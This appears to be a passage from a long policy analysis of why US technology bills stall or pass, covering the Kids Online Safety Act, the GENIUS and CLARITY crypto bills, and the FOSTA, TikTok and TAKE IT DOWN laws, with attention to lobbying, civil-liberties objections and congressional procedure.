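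The sponsors also had a strategic reason to refuse the House text. Congress rarely returns quickly to a subject after legislating on it, so accepting that text could have delayed the duty of care for many years. The Democrat Bill Foster took the opposite view, telling Politico that members have to vote for imperfect things "all the time in this business" and that there would be other chances to improve the bill. Who is right depends on how likely a stronger law is. In 2024 the sponsors' bill won 91 votes in the Senate, but the House did not pass it.

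The stalemate continued on September 30, when Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent and the Republican Rand Paul objected. Paul warned of a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" (quoted in Ibrahim, 2026, *Rand Paul was right to block the Senate's attempt to censor the internet*), a phrase he had also used about the bill in July 2024, according to the Congressional Record.

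Paul's objection only blocked passage by unanimous consent. KOSA had about 75 cosponsors, so it could probably have won a cloture vote. But Thune would have had to set aside several days of floor time just before the midterm elections for a bill the House was unlikely to accept. In October, members of both chambers were still calling the duty of care a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). The article also reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican, hoped to add a ban on social media accounts for under-16s to any final package, which would give negotiators another dispute to settle.

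By mid-November, senators hoped to attach a different measure to the annual defense bill. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the measure would let more victims of online sexual exploitation sue platforms and that committee leaders had included it in a package of amendments. As of early December, the chambers have announced no compromise on KOSA and the KIDS Act, and both bills will expire in January unless the chambers reach one.

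### The objections, and how the sponsors answered them

Some of KOSA's opponents have no financial interest in the outcome, and their objections would remain if every technology company stopped lobbying.

The oldest is about free expression. A platform can't easily tell a post that encourages self-starvation from one by a teenager describing her recovery. If the FTC can punish it for recommending the first, and there is no penalty for hiding the second, its safest course is to hide both. David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that KOSA would let the government define constitutionally protected content as dangerous to minors (in Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

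The sponsors reply that they are regulating design. They point out that the bill would not stop a minor from deliberately searching for something, and that it protects material meant to help people recover. This is a good answer for features such as late-night notifications, which a company can turn off without judging anyone's speech. It works less well for recommendation algorithms, because whether an endless stream of videos contributes to an eating disorder depends on what the videos are about. A similar concern led a federal appeals court to block part of a California law on designing services for children in 2024. The law required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and the court thought this would probably violate the First Amendment.

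The House text reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It would require platforms to have policies on the "sale or use" of drugs and alcohol. In an article on Techdirt's *kids act* page, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation asks whether a 15-year-old could still post that a friend is drinking too much. Mullin also argues that KOSA would push social media platforms to check ages, though neither chamber's version requires it. If a regulator can later decide that a company should have known a user was 16, the company has a strong reason to find out, and it can only identify teenagers by checking adults too. That means collecting identity documents or scanning faces, and face scans make more mistakes with some groups, including people of color and people with disabilities.

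The sponsors' disclaimer therefore means only that the law does not order age checks. It does not guarantee that a company can safely do without them. Supporters can fairly answer that large platforms already estimate users' ages for advertising, though a small forum may not.

Encryption raises a similar difficulty. On an end-to-end encrypted service, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company can't check it for drug sales or grooming. Mullin argues that a duty to "address" those harms would push companies to weaken encryption or restrict private messaging. The final House edits made this problem worse. They removed a clause saying that the bill should not be read as requiring features that weaken security tools such as encryption, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The Senate bill also covers messaging apps, so its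 duty of care raises the same concern.

Concern about how the bill would affect LGBT teenagers has changed with who would enforce it. In a 2023 interview, Blackburn added to that concern by naming the protection of children from "the transgender in this culture" as a conservative priority shortly before she discussed KOSA. Her office said the bill would not target or censor any community. A 2024 revision that stopped state attorneys general from enforcing the duty of care satisfied several groups because they trusted the FTC more than officials in some states. By August 2026 the FTC was under Trump's control. In the *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026), Democratic Sen. Edward Markey accused the agency of targeting transgender children and said his concerns about the bill were "especially heightened".

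Conservatives had worried about the same power in 2024, when Democrats ran the agency. A broad duty of care gives its enforcer wide discretion, and each party can imagine the other enforcing it. The clause on viewpoints helps, but a regulator who wanted to discourage a topic could call it a design problem.

### Lobbyists and parents

Meta reported to Congress that it spent about $19 million on federal lobbying in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, the year KOSA came closest to passing. These totals cover everything Meta lobbied on, including AI, privacy and competition law. Companies have to disclose which bills they lobby on but not how much they spend on each, so nobody outside Meta can say how much of the $24 million went to lobbying on KOSA.

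The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed KOSA in a letter to the Senate committee before the August markup. It said that parents should have the main responsibility for children's online habits and that the bill's standards were vague, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). NetChoice, another trade group, thinks both bills are unconstitutional but called the House version "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's. An industry source told Roll Call that companies were more familiar with the House's "reasonable" standard than with a duty of care. This preference for the House bill supports the sponsors' view that it would demand less of companies. It doesn't establish that lobbyists got the duty of care removed, since many House Republicans had objected to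 the duty on free-speech grounds for two years.

The industry is also divided. Snap and Microsoft endorsed KOSA in 2024, and Apple followed in 2025. Apple and Microsoft earn comparatively little from children's time on social media, so they risked less by supporting the bill than Meta would have.

On the other side are parents whose children died after bullying, drug sales or sexual extortion online. They have filled hearing rooms since 2024. At the August markup they held up pictures of their children on placards, and Cantwell talked about young people in her state who had died from fentanyl pills bought through dealers on Snapchat. Blumenthal and Blackburn credited "courageous families" with the committee's vote. Some parents have also worked on the wording of the legislation. Maurine Molak, a campaigner from San Antonio, told The Washington Times that the 2025 House draft would not force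 meaningful changes and would override good state laws that parents had fought for.

Children's advocates disagree about the KIDS Act, however. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported it before the House vote, while Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, still supports the Senate's KOSA. The parents have had the most influence in the Senate, where few members want to vote against them in public. The parents had less power over Johnson in 2024 because he could stop the bill without a vote.

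### What the delay did to the text

The Senate bill is better drafted than it was in 2022. Its sponsors narrowed the mental health harms it covers, removed state attorneys general's power to enforce the duty of care, and ruled out enforcement based on viewpoint. Critics forced most of these changes by holding the bill up. If Congress had passed the 2022 version, a court might well have blocked it by now.

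In the House, the delay had mixed effects. The bill lost its duty of care, and with it the strongest reason for companies to change their products. But between March and June 2026 it gained privacy rules and lost provisions that could have overridden stricter state laws, because Republican leaders chose a procedure that needed Democratic votes. The encryption clause disappeared in the last few days, when hardly anyone had time to study the text. Cantwell complained that she had not understood the bill until she had a chance to analyze it.

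Delay has also made agreement harder. In 2022 even a weak federal law would have given most families protections they lacked. Since then states have passed their own laws and plaintiffs have started to win in court, so parents now have something to lose from a federal bill, much as Californians did with privacy. The White House has complicated matters further by working with Blackburn on a package that would combine KOSA with limits on some state AI laws. Congress did pass the narrower TAKE IT DOWN Act, on intimate images posted without consent, in 2025.

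## Cryptocurrency: a stablecoin law passed and a wider market law stalled

In July 2025, two months after the TAKE IT DOWN Act, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a kind of cryptocurrency. The House passed a much larger bill on the rest of the cryptocurrency market the same day it gave the stablecoin law final approval, but the larger bill failed in the Senate in September 2026. The industry had lobbied for both. The two bills therefore help test the common explanation that privacy and children's safety bills fail because Congress regulates technology companies only when they want it to.

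A cryptocurrency is a digital token that people can trade without a bank because many computers keep a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what.

### FTX and the hearings of December 2022

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, let customers buy, sell and store cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave heavily to political campaigns and testified before congressional committees three times between December 2021 and May 2022. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money after a news report raised doubts about Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. FTX had passed billions of dollars in customer deposits to Alameda and couldn't cover the withdrawals. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11, about $8 billion short, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

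Three congressional committees held hearings in the first half of December. Police in the Bahamas arrested Bankman-Fried the evening before he was due to testify at one of them. John Ray, the insolvency specialist who had taken over FTX, told the House Financial Services Committee that the case was "old-fashioned embezzlement".

Congress already had a bill to expand the powers of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises trading in futures and similar contracts on goods such as wheat and oil. The leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee, Democrat Debbie Stabenow and Republican John Boozman, had introduced it in August. When people buy a commodity outright, the CFTC can punish fraud, but it can't license the exchange or routinely inspect its books. The bill would have given it those powers over cryptocurrency exchanges and required exchanges to keep customers' money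 separate from their own. But Bankman-Fried had lobbied for the bill, which made it awkward to champion after his arrest. It expired in early January 2023, less than eight weeks after the bankruptcy, along with a broader bill by senators Cynthia Lummis and Kirsten Gillibrand. House negotiators also ran out of time to finish a stablecoin bill.

The next Congress had two full years and didn't pass a law either, so the short calendar can't be the whole explanation. Members agreed that FTX was a disaster but drew opposite lessons from it. Some thought it showed that exchanges needed a regulator. Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and his colleague Elizabeth Warren were more worried that special rules would make a dangerous product look safe. It also mattered that prosecutors could punish Bankman-Fried under existing laws against stealing customers' deposits,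 so the most visible demand for justice didn't require a new law. In May 2024 the House passed a market bill by 279 to 136, with 71 Democrats in favor, but the Senate never took it up.

### Why the industry wanted a law

By then many cryptocurrency companies wanted Congress to act, mainly because of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC regulates securities such as company shares, whose issuers must register and publish audited accounts. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, an investment can count as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from others' efforts.

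Suppose a start-up sells tokens to pay for building an online storage network. Buyers hope the founders' work will raise the tokens' price, which makes the tokens look a lot like shares. Ten years later, thousands of unrelated people may run the network, with no company left to publish accounts. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, held that most tokens were securities and that exchanges selling them were breaking the law. In June 2023 the SEC sued Binance and Coinbase, two of the largest exchanges. A month later a federal judge ruled that the company Ripple had broken the law when it sold its token directly to institutions, but not when it sold it through public exchanges.

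Crypto companies said they wanted legal certainty, but a strict law would have provided that too, so they evidently wanted it on favorable terms. After Trump took office in 2025, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, and the agency's approach "changed radically" under a chair who had advised the industry, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). From then on, companies wanted a statute mainly because a future SEC chair couldn't easily undo it.

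### Fairshake and the election of 2024

The industry also spent heavily on elections, mostly through Fairshake and two affiliated super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates). Their main backers were Coinbase, Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026), an article in a magazine critical of the industry, cryptocurrency interests spent $133 million on congressional races in the 2024 cycle. About $40 million of this went toward defeating Brown in Ohio, and another $10 million supported Ruben Gallego, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Arizona. The advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency.

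Brown lost, and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". But Brown might well have lost even if Fairshake had not spent money against him. He lost by less than four points in a state that Trump carried by eleven, in one of the most expensive Senate races ever held.

The industry's overall success rate is even weaker evidence, because the industry backed many candidates who were already likely to win. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, looked at the 2024 endorsements of Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to Coinbase. Forecasts had given 82% of the endorsed candidates at least a 75% chance of winning.

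The spending could still have influenced Congress even if it changed few votes in the election. A senator who thinks that $40 million ended Brown's career has a reason to avoid a fight with the industry, even if the money did not decide the Ohio race. It is hard to measure how many members reasoned this way.

### The GENIUS Act

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer sells each token for a dollar and promises to buy it back for the same amount on request. People use stablecoins to trade other cryptocurrencies and to send money abroad.

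The main danger is a run. Imagine an issuer that has sold a billion tokens at $1 each and put $200 million of the proceeds into risky loans. If the loans lose half their value, the issuer has $900 million left. The first 900 million tokens can still be redeemed in full and the remaining 100 million are worthless, so every holder has a reason to get out first. In March 2023, even the token of a fairly careful issuer, Circle, fell below 90 cents because some of its reserves were stuck in a failed bank.

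The GENIUS Act, which Trump signed on July 18, 2025, lets only approved issuers sell payment stablecoins in the United States. They must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every token, in cash, bank deposits, short-term government debt or similar assets. They must also publish the contents of their reserves every month, have an accounting firm examine the reports, and follow anti-money-laundering rules. If an issuer goes bankrupt, its token holders have priority over other creditors. Smaller issuers can choose state supervision, but those with more than $10 billion in tokens generally need a federal regulator. Issuers can't pay interest on the tokens or suggest that the government insures them.

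The GENIUS Act almost failed on May 8, 2025, when a motion to start debate got 48 of the 60 votes it needed. White's *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* lists Gallego and Gillibrand among the Democrats who voted no. Some of the Democratic opponents had cosponsored the bill. World Liberty Financial, a Trump family company, had launched a stablecoin, and an Emirati state-owned firm was using it to invest $2 billion in Binance. Republicans refused to add a clause barring Trump and other senior officials from such businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto-Backed Stablecoin Bill Blocked Amid Trump Furor* (2025). Some Democrats also complained that they had no final text to vote on.

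Negotiators then strengthened protections for customers if an issuer goes bankrupt and limited large technology companies' ability to issue stablecoins. They also added a clause about ethics rules for members of Congress and senior officials, but it didn't stop the President's family from profiting. On June 17 the bill passed the Senate by 68 to 30. Fortune (2025) counted 18 Democrats in favor and reported that most of the others objected that the bill didn't address Trump's interests. In the House, 102 Democrats voted for it.

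Fear of Fairshake may have influenced some of the 18, but they also had reasons to prefer this bill to no law. Stablecoins were already in wide use with little federal supervision, and the negotiations had produced stronger protections. In terms of Krehbiel's model, current law was loose enough that members with quite different preferences could all gain from the bill. Banks also got the ban on interest they badly wanted, since an issuer that paid interest would have competed directly for their deposits.

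Gallego's votes show that campaign money does not guarantee support for a bill. Cryptocurrency super PACs had spent $10 million supporting him, but he opposed the bill in May and backed it only after the negotiations.

### The CLARITY Act and two regulators

The Digital Asset Market Clarity Act covers most other tokens and the exchanges that trade them. The House passed it on July 17, 2025, by 294 to 134.

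In the House version, the SEC would oversee a token like the storage company's while buyers still depended on its founders. The token would move to the CFTC once no person or group controlled the network and the issuer had the blockchain certified as "mature", according to a summary in *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a page in Amendment's legislation database. Exchanges would have to register and keep customers' assets separate, as the 2022 bill had proposed. Some decentralized services, which run on software without a company holding customers' money, would be exempt from certain rules.

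The CFTC, which is far smaller than the SEC, would get most of the authority. NPR reports that critics saw this as a way for the industry to avoid scrutiny. Industry executives denied it. Coinbase's vice chair, Ryan VanGrack, told NPR that tens of millions of Americans were buying products without clear oversight, and that people who hate cryptocurrency should also want it regulated.

Whether the bill would loosen or tighten regulation depends on whether most tokens were already securities, as Gensler argued. If they were, the bill would exempt them from rules that protect investors. If they weren't, it would bring supervision to exchanges that no federal agency routinely inspects. The courts had not given a general answer.

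Dividing authority between the SEC and the CFTC also divided the work in Congress. The banking committees oversee the SEC, while the agriculture committees oversee the CFTC because it grew out of the regulation of farm futures. CLARITY therefore needed approval from two Senate committees, whereas the GENIUS Act had gone through only one. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its part in January 2026, when the industry had nearly $200 million ready to spend on the midterms, according to Fortune (2026). The Senate Banking Committee approved the bill 15 to 9 on May 14, with two Democrats joining the Republicans. Its chair, Tim Scott, said that "Washington can still work together".

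| Date | Bill and vote | Result | Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2025 | GENIUS, Senate cloture to start debate | 48–49, failed | 0 |
| June 17, 2025 | GENIUS, Senate passage | 68–30 | 18 |
| July 17, 2025 | GENIUS, House passage | 308–122 | 102 |
| July 17, 2025 | CLARITY, House passage | 294–134 | More than 70 |
| May 14, 2026 | CLARITY, Senate Banking Committee | 15–9 | 2 |
| September 15, 2026 | CLARITY, Senate cloture to start debate | 49–50, failed | 0 |

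### Trump's businesses

The two Democrats in the committee majority, Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland, later said they would not support the bill on the Senate floor without a concrete ethics rule, according to NOTUS's *Senate Punts Crypto Bill, But Regulation Fight Likely Before Midterms*. The committee had already rejected an ethics amendment from Democrat Chris Van Hollen. Republican Bernie Moreno, who had beaten Brown in 2024, argued that the amendment was out of order and that the allegations against the Trump family were unproven, Coinspeaker reported.

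Trump's financial disclosures then made the dispute harder to avoid. He reported more than $1.4 billion in income from his family's cryptocurrency ventures in 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. Negotiators also disagreed about enforcement. Democrats wanted state attorneys general to be able to sue, since a ban that only the Justice Department could enforce would depend on officials who answer to the President. CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act momentum slows to a crawl as lawmakers clash* reports that Democrats accused Republicans and the White House of backing away from a deal.

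In July Republicans offered a draft to stop elected officials from profiting from cryptocurrency. Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, said the draft did not clearly block the main ways Trump had made his money. For some revenue and family arrangements, it did not clearly require officials to sell the assets or put them in a blind trust.

Democrats also had electoral reasons to hold out. Ron Hammond of the cryptocurrency firm Wintermute told Fortune in July that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had directed his party to focus its midterm campaign on Trump and alleged corruption. Voting for the bill would have undercut that message. But 12 Senate Democrats had asked for limits on officials' cryptocurrency businesses in September 2025, long before the campaign, so the demand wasn't just an election tactic.

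### Banks and stablecoin rewards

The GENIUS Act bans stablecoin issuers from paying interest, but it doesn't clearly stop an exchange from paying customers who keep stablecoins there. If an exchange offered a 4% reward, customers of a small bank with $100 million in deposits might move $10 million into stablecoins. The issuer would use most of the money to buy government debt. Much of that money may end up in other banks, but the small bank would have to pay more for deposits or lend less. The customers who moved their savings would earn more, so the reward harms the bank more clearly than it harms the public.

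Banks wanted CLARITY to close this gap. Coinbase rejected two drafts that restricted rewards, according to the trade site Stablecoin Insider's *CLARITY Act Cloture* (2026). In May, Alsobrooks and the Republican Thom Tillis negotiated a compromise that would restrict rewards for simply holding stablecoins but allow them for activity such as making payments. Banks still objected, and the American Bankers Association publicly urged bank chief executives to press committee members for tighter language, as Long (2026) reported on the day of the markup.

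### The vote of September 15, 2026

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, filed for cloture on CLARITY at 4:52 a.m. on August 8, just before the summer recess. The motion concerned only whether to start debate, and rewards, ethics and rules against illicit finance were all still in dispute. Thune gave the bill the Senate's first floor time in September, ahead of the SAVE America Act, Trump's top legislative priority.

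The motion failed by 49 votes to 50, with no Democrats in favor and four Republicans against, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026). Tillis was one of the four, and Davis-Diver describes his switch to "no" as procedural. The other three, including Susan Collins of Maine, cited the effect on community bank lending.

Republicans held 53 seats, so even a united party would have needed seven Democrats. Bank lobbying directly accounted for at most three lost votes, and the bill could have failed even with those votes. Losing the Democrats who had helped pass the GENIUS Act mattered much more. They included Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who faced a difficult reelection and might have been expected to fear the industry's money.

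Democrats who wanted a different market law also had less reason to compromise in 2026. They had a good chance of winning Congress in November and writing the next bill themselves, while a law passed in September could have locked in a division of authority that many of them disliked. Waiting left exchanges under an SEC that was friendly to them, but the next administration could change the SEC's policy without Congress.

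### The 2026 election and what came after

Brown won back a Senate seat in Ohio in November, even though cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million to defeat him and support his opponent. The industry also lost Bryan Steil, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets. Cryptocurrency groups spent between $170 million and a little over $200 million on the midterms, depending on the count. Grigera Naón (2026) calculates in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans and $30 million supporting Democrats.

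Fairshake had still won 29 of its 34 races by the next day, although several remained uncalled, according to *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026). As in 2024, safe races inflated the total. Only three of the six House candidates on whom it spent at least $1 million had won by then. Neither Brown's defeat in 2024 nor his victory in 2026, a very good year for Democrats, proves whether the money affected his races. But his victory does make the industry's threats less frightening, and White argues that much of Fairshake's leverage depends on lawmakers being scared of it.

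Lummis was still pressing for CLARITY in mid-November. She said the bill would cover anything "economically or functionally equivalent to a security", responding to Democrats who feared that companies would disguise shares as tokens. In *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*, Daodu (2026) considers passage before the January 3 deadline unlikely and cites reports that House Democrats are discussing a broader bill for the next Congress, based on investor protections that Maxine Waters proposed.

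Agencies can act in the meantime, and *Cloture Filed on Clarity Act Motion to Proceed* (Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CFTC planned to write cryptocurrency rules whether or not the bill passed. But PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously* (2026) notes that companies have to decide how much to invest under rules that a later administration could change.

### Do technology bills pass when industry wants them?

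The cryptocurrency industry wanted both bills and got one, so its support was not enough on its own, though it may have helped a great deal. Well-funded companies pushed for the GENIUS Act, while KOSA faced opposition from several of the largest companies it would regulate. The effect of industry support is hard to isolate with only two bills to compare, especially as they also differed in length, timing and the number of committees involved.

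"Industry" also covers companies with different interests. Stablecoin issuers could accept a ban on paying interest in exchange for a law that made their product more respectable, and the same ban reassured banks. By 2026 exchanges and banks were fighting over the same deposits, and negotiators couldn't fully satisfy both. The President's own businesses then created another dispute, which neither exchanges nor banks could settle because Democrats wanted a concession from him.

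The GENIUS Act is partly a law to legitimize a market rather than to reduce risk. Thune praised it as "light-touch", and Lang and Price describe it as a law to promote stablecoin adoption. But its reserve rules address a real danger, and issuers had a commercial reason to accept them, since more people will hold a token they trust. Federal approval may also draw in money that would otherwise stay in insured bank accounts. The law's safety benefits depend on regulators, who missed their July 2026 deadline for writing the detailed rules. The law takes effect no later than January 18, 2027.

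CLARITY would do more to legitimize its market. It would require exchanges to hold customers' assets in separate accounts, which addresses the failure that ruined FTX's customers, though FTX ran its main exchange offshore and its managers were already willing to break the law. The bill's larger effect would be to settle which tokens are exempt from the SEC's securities rules. Buyers might therefore be safer from exchanges that steal deposits but have less protection from founders who sell worthless tokens.

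## Three technology laws that passed

The stalled bills on privacy, children's safety and cryptocurrency had a lot in common. Companies fought over their terms, critics had serious objections to the text, and several committees or leaders could hold them up. Someone who studies only failed bills can't tell whether these problems stopped them, because the bills that passed may have had the same problems. If every failed bill had gone to two committees, for instance, that would look like a cause of failure unless the successful bills had gone to two committees as well.

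Three laws that passed are a useful check on explanations of why other technology bills fail: a 2018 law on websites that assist sex trafficking, a 2024 law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned, and the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The GENIUS Act also passed, but the industry it regulates had asked for it.

### FOSTA, 2018

Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. If someone libels a neighbor on a forum, the neighbor can sue the author but not the forum. Traffickers used Backpage, a classified advertising site, to sell children for sex, and Backpage relied on this protection. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that section 230 blocked a lawsuit against the site by three young victims.

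The Senate had meanwhile begun an 18-month investigation, led by Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Claire McCaskill. King & Spalding's *Senate Approves Online Human Trafficking Bill To Amend Section 230* describes this investigation as the origin of the law. The investigation found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs that children were being sold. On April 3, 2017, Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA, and Portman and Richard Blumenthal led a similar bill in the Senate.

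Google, Facebook and other large companies opposed the Senate bill through their trade group, the Internet Association, until November 2017. According to The Hill's *Internet companies announce support for revised sex-trafficking bill*, they changed sides after negotiators narrowed the definition of taking part in trafficking from "knowing conduct" that helps it to "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" it. The earlier wording might have made a company liable for knowingly running a messaging service that a trafficker happened to use, while the new wording required the company to know that it was helping a trafficker. The companies had also just been through hostile hearings on Russian political advertising, which gave them another reason to avoid a fight.

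The final law made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. It also let states prosecute such websites and let trafficking victims sue them, despite section 230. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it on April 11, 2018, just over a year after its introduction. LegiScan's *US HB1865* (2018) shows that the bill went to two House committees, but only Judiciary held a markup, and Energy and Commerce let the bill proceed without one.

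The remaining opponents had serious arguments. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat and one of the two senators who voted no, told colleagues that the bill would chill speech and make traffickers harder to prosecute. Reason reported that he thought Facebook liked such laws because they would "pull up the ladder" behind it, leaving new companies unable to afford the legal risk. The Justice Department had constitutional objections. *Oppose H. R. 1865* (2018), a letter from the American Civil Liberties Union, said existing law might well be enough to punish the worst sites. In the House debate, though, supporters talked about named victims, and few members wanted to respond with an argument about liability standards. The Congressional Record (2018) includes the story of Alexa, a 15-year-old whom a man befriended on social media, chained up and forced to have sex for money.

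### The TikTok law, 2024

US officials feared that the Chinese government could make TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, hand over data on some 170 million American users or adjust the app's recommendations to spread propaganda. In March 2023 the House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, who struggled to convince members that user data was safe, according to CBS News' *TikTok CEO faces intense questioning from House committee* (2023). Senators had just proposed the RESTRICT Act, which would have let the Commerce Department act against a wide range of technology from six hostile countries. The bill had White House support and sponsors from both parties, but it stalled after critics complained that it granted too much power.

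The bill that passed was much narrower. Republican Mike Gallagher and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced it on March 5, 2024. It covered apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and named ByteDance and TikTok. App stores and hosting companies would have to drop TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. Two days later, after a classified briefing, the Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 50 to 0. TikTok had asked its users to phone Congress, and the flood of calls seems to have annoyed members more than it persuaded them. The House passed the bill on March 13 by 352 to 65, under suspension of the rules.

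The TikTok bill then slowed in the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, whose committee had jurisdiction, wanted changes. House leaders lengthened the deadline for a sale from six months to nine, with one possible extension of 90 days, and added the bill to a package of military aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The Senate passed the package by 79 to 18 on April 23, and President Biden signed it the next day, 50 days after the bill's introduction. Leaders of both parties badly wanted the package, though it was not strictly a must-pass bill. Senators who supported aid to Ukraine could not easily vote against TikTok's sale, so the 79 votes are poor evidence of what those senators thought about the app.

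The opponents included TikTok, civil liberties groups and members of both parties who saw the law as a restriction on speech. Donald Trump, then a candidate, also opposed it, although he had tried to ban the app in 2020.

The aid package also contained a law that stops data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to the same four countries. Its sponsors were Frank Pallone and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who never got a general privacy bill to the House floor. They could agree much more easily on protecting data from China than from American companies.

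### The TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025

In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn her photographs into nude images and shared them on Snapchat. Her senator, Republican Ted Cruz, has said the images stayed up for about nine months, until he stepped in. He and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in June 2024. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish real or AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent. Platforms must remove such an image, and identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces this duty, and the act gives victims no right to sue. It leaves state laws on such images in place, as the National Law Review (2026) notes.

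The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent in December 2024. House leaders put it into a must-pass spending bill, but Trump and Elon Musk attacked the spending bill as a whole. Leaders replaced that bill with a much shorter one that left out the Act, which expired when the 118th Congress ended. Cruz and Klobuchar reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously again in February, and the House followed in April by 409 votes to 2. Trump signed it on May 19, 11 months after it was first introduced.

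The text had hardly changed between the two attempts, but in the meantime Melania Trump had taken up the bill, invited victims to the Capitol and pressed the House to act. That suggests White House support mattered a good deal. The House also had several months to consider the bill in 2025, compared with less than three weeks in December 2024, so the extra time may also have helped it pass.

Meta, Google and Snap supported the act, which required little new work from them because they already had systems for removing such images. The main opponents, digital rights groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that the act has no specific penalty for false removal requests. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but lawful picture falls under the act, and the platform would have two days to decide. The platform risks a fine if it wrongly leaves the picture up, but the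 act protects it from liability if it takes the picture down in good faith.

### What the three laws share

| Feature | FOSTA | TikTok law | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow subject | Websites that promote prostitution or assist trafficking | Apps controlled from four countries, chiefly TikTok | Intimate images posted without consent |
| Identifiable victims or adversary | Trafficked children; Backpage | The Chinese government | Teenage girls and other victims |
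| Cost to large US companies | Low after the 2017 changes | Low for most; rivals could gain users | Low |
| Conflict with state law | Little; states gained power to prosecute | Little | Little; state laws stand |
| President's support | Yes | Yes | Yes, strongly |
| Must-pass or similar bill | No | Yes, foreign aid | No; an attempt failed |

All three laws dealt with a narrow problem and had victims or an adversary that members of Congress could name in a speech. By the time of the final vote, none threatened the main business of a large American company. None overrode stricter state protections, so California's delegation, for example, had no state law to defend. Each had the President's support.

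These features overlap, so they are not five separate causes. FOSTA, for example, placed little burden on Google partly because negotiators had narrowed it. The features also don't guarantee that a bill will become law. In July 2024 the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who made or shared them. The bill had a narrow subject and sympathetic victims, and it threatened no large company, but it expired that winter without passing the House.

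The comparison is more useful for ruling out simple explanations. Free-speech objections didn't stop any of these laws. FOSTA passed despite referral to two committees, criticism from the Justice Department, and early opposition from Google and Facebook, though the two companies got the text changed first. KOSA also has the support of grieving parents and leaves stricter state laws in place, but it covers many more harms and could force Meta to redesign its products. General privacy bills would cost companies even more, and the versions that came closest to passing would have overridden state laws. Three laws are too few to establish which of these differences matters most.

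### What happened after the signatures

Federal prosecutors hardly used FOSTA's new crime in its first three years. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that they had brought one case for an aggravated violation by March 2021. No court had awarded a victim damages under the new provision, and a judge had dismissed the one suit, which sought $26 million. Officials told GAO that the law was new and could not apply to earlier conduct, and that prosecutors had done well with racketeering and money laundering charges. They had used those charges against Backpage's operators, and federal authorities seized the site on April 6, 2018, five days before Trump signed FOSTA. So the ACLU seems to have been right that the government could punish the law's main target without FOSTA.

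GAO's count does not cover everything FOSTA changed. The law also weakened section 230's protection, allowing victims to sue under an older trafficking statute and states to bring prosecutions. The defendant in the one aggravated case, the owner of CityXGuide, later pleaded guilty. He received more than eight years in prison and had to forfeit over $15 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office (2022).

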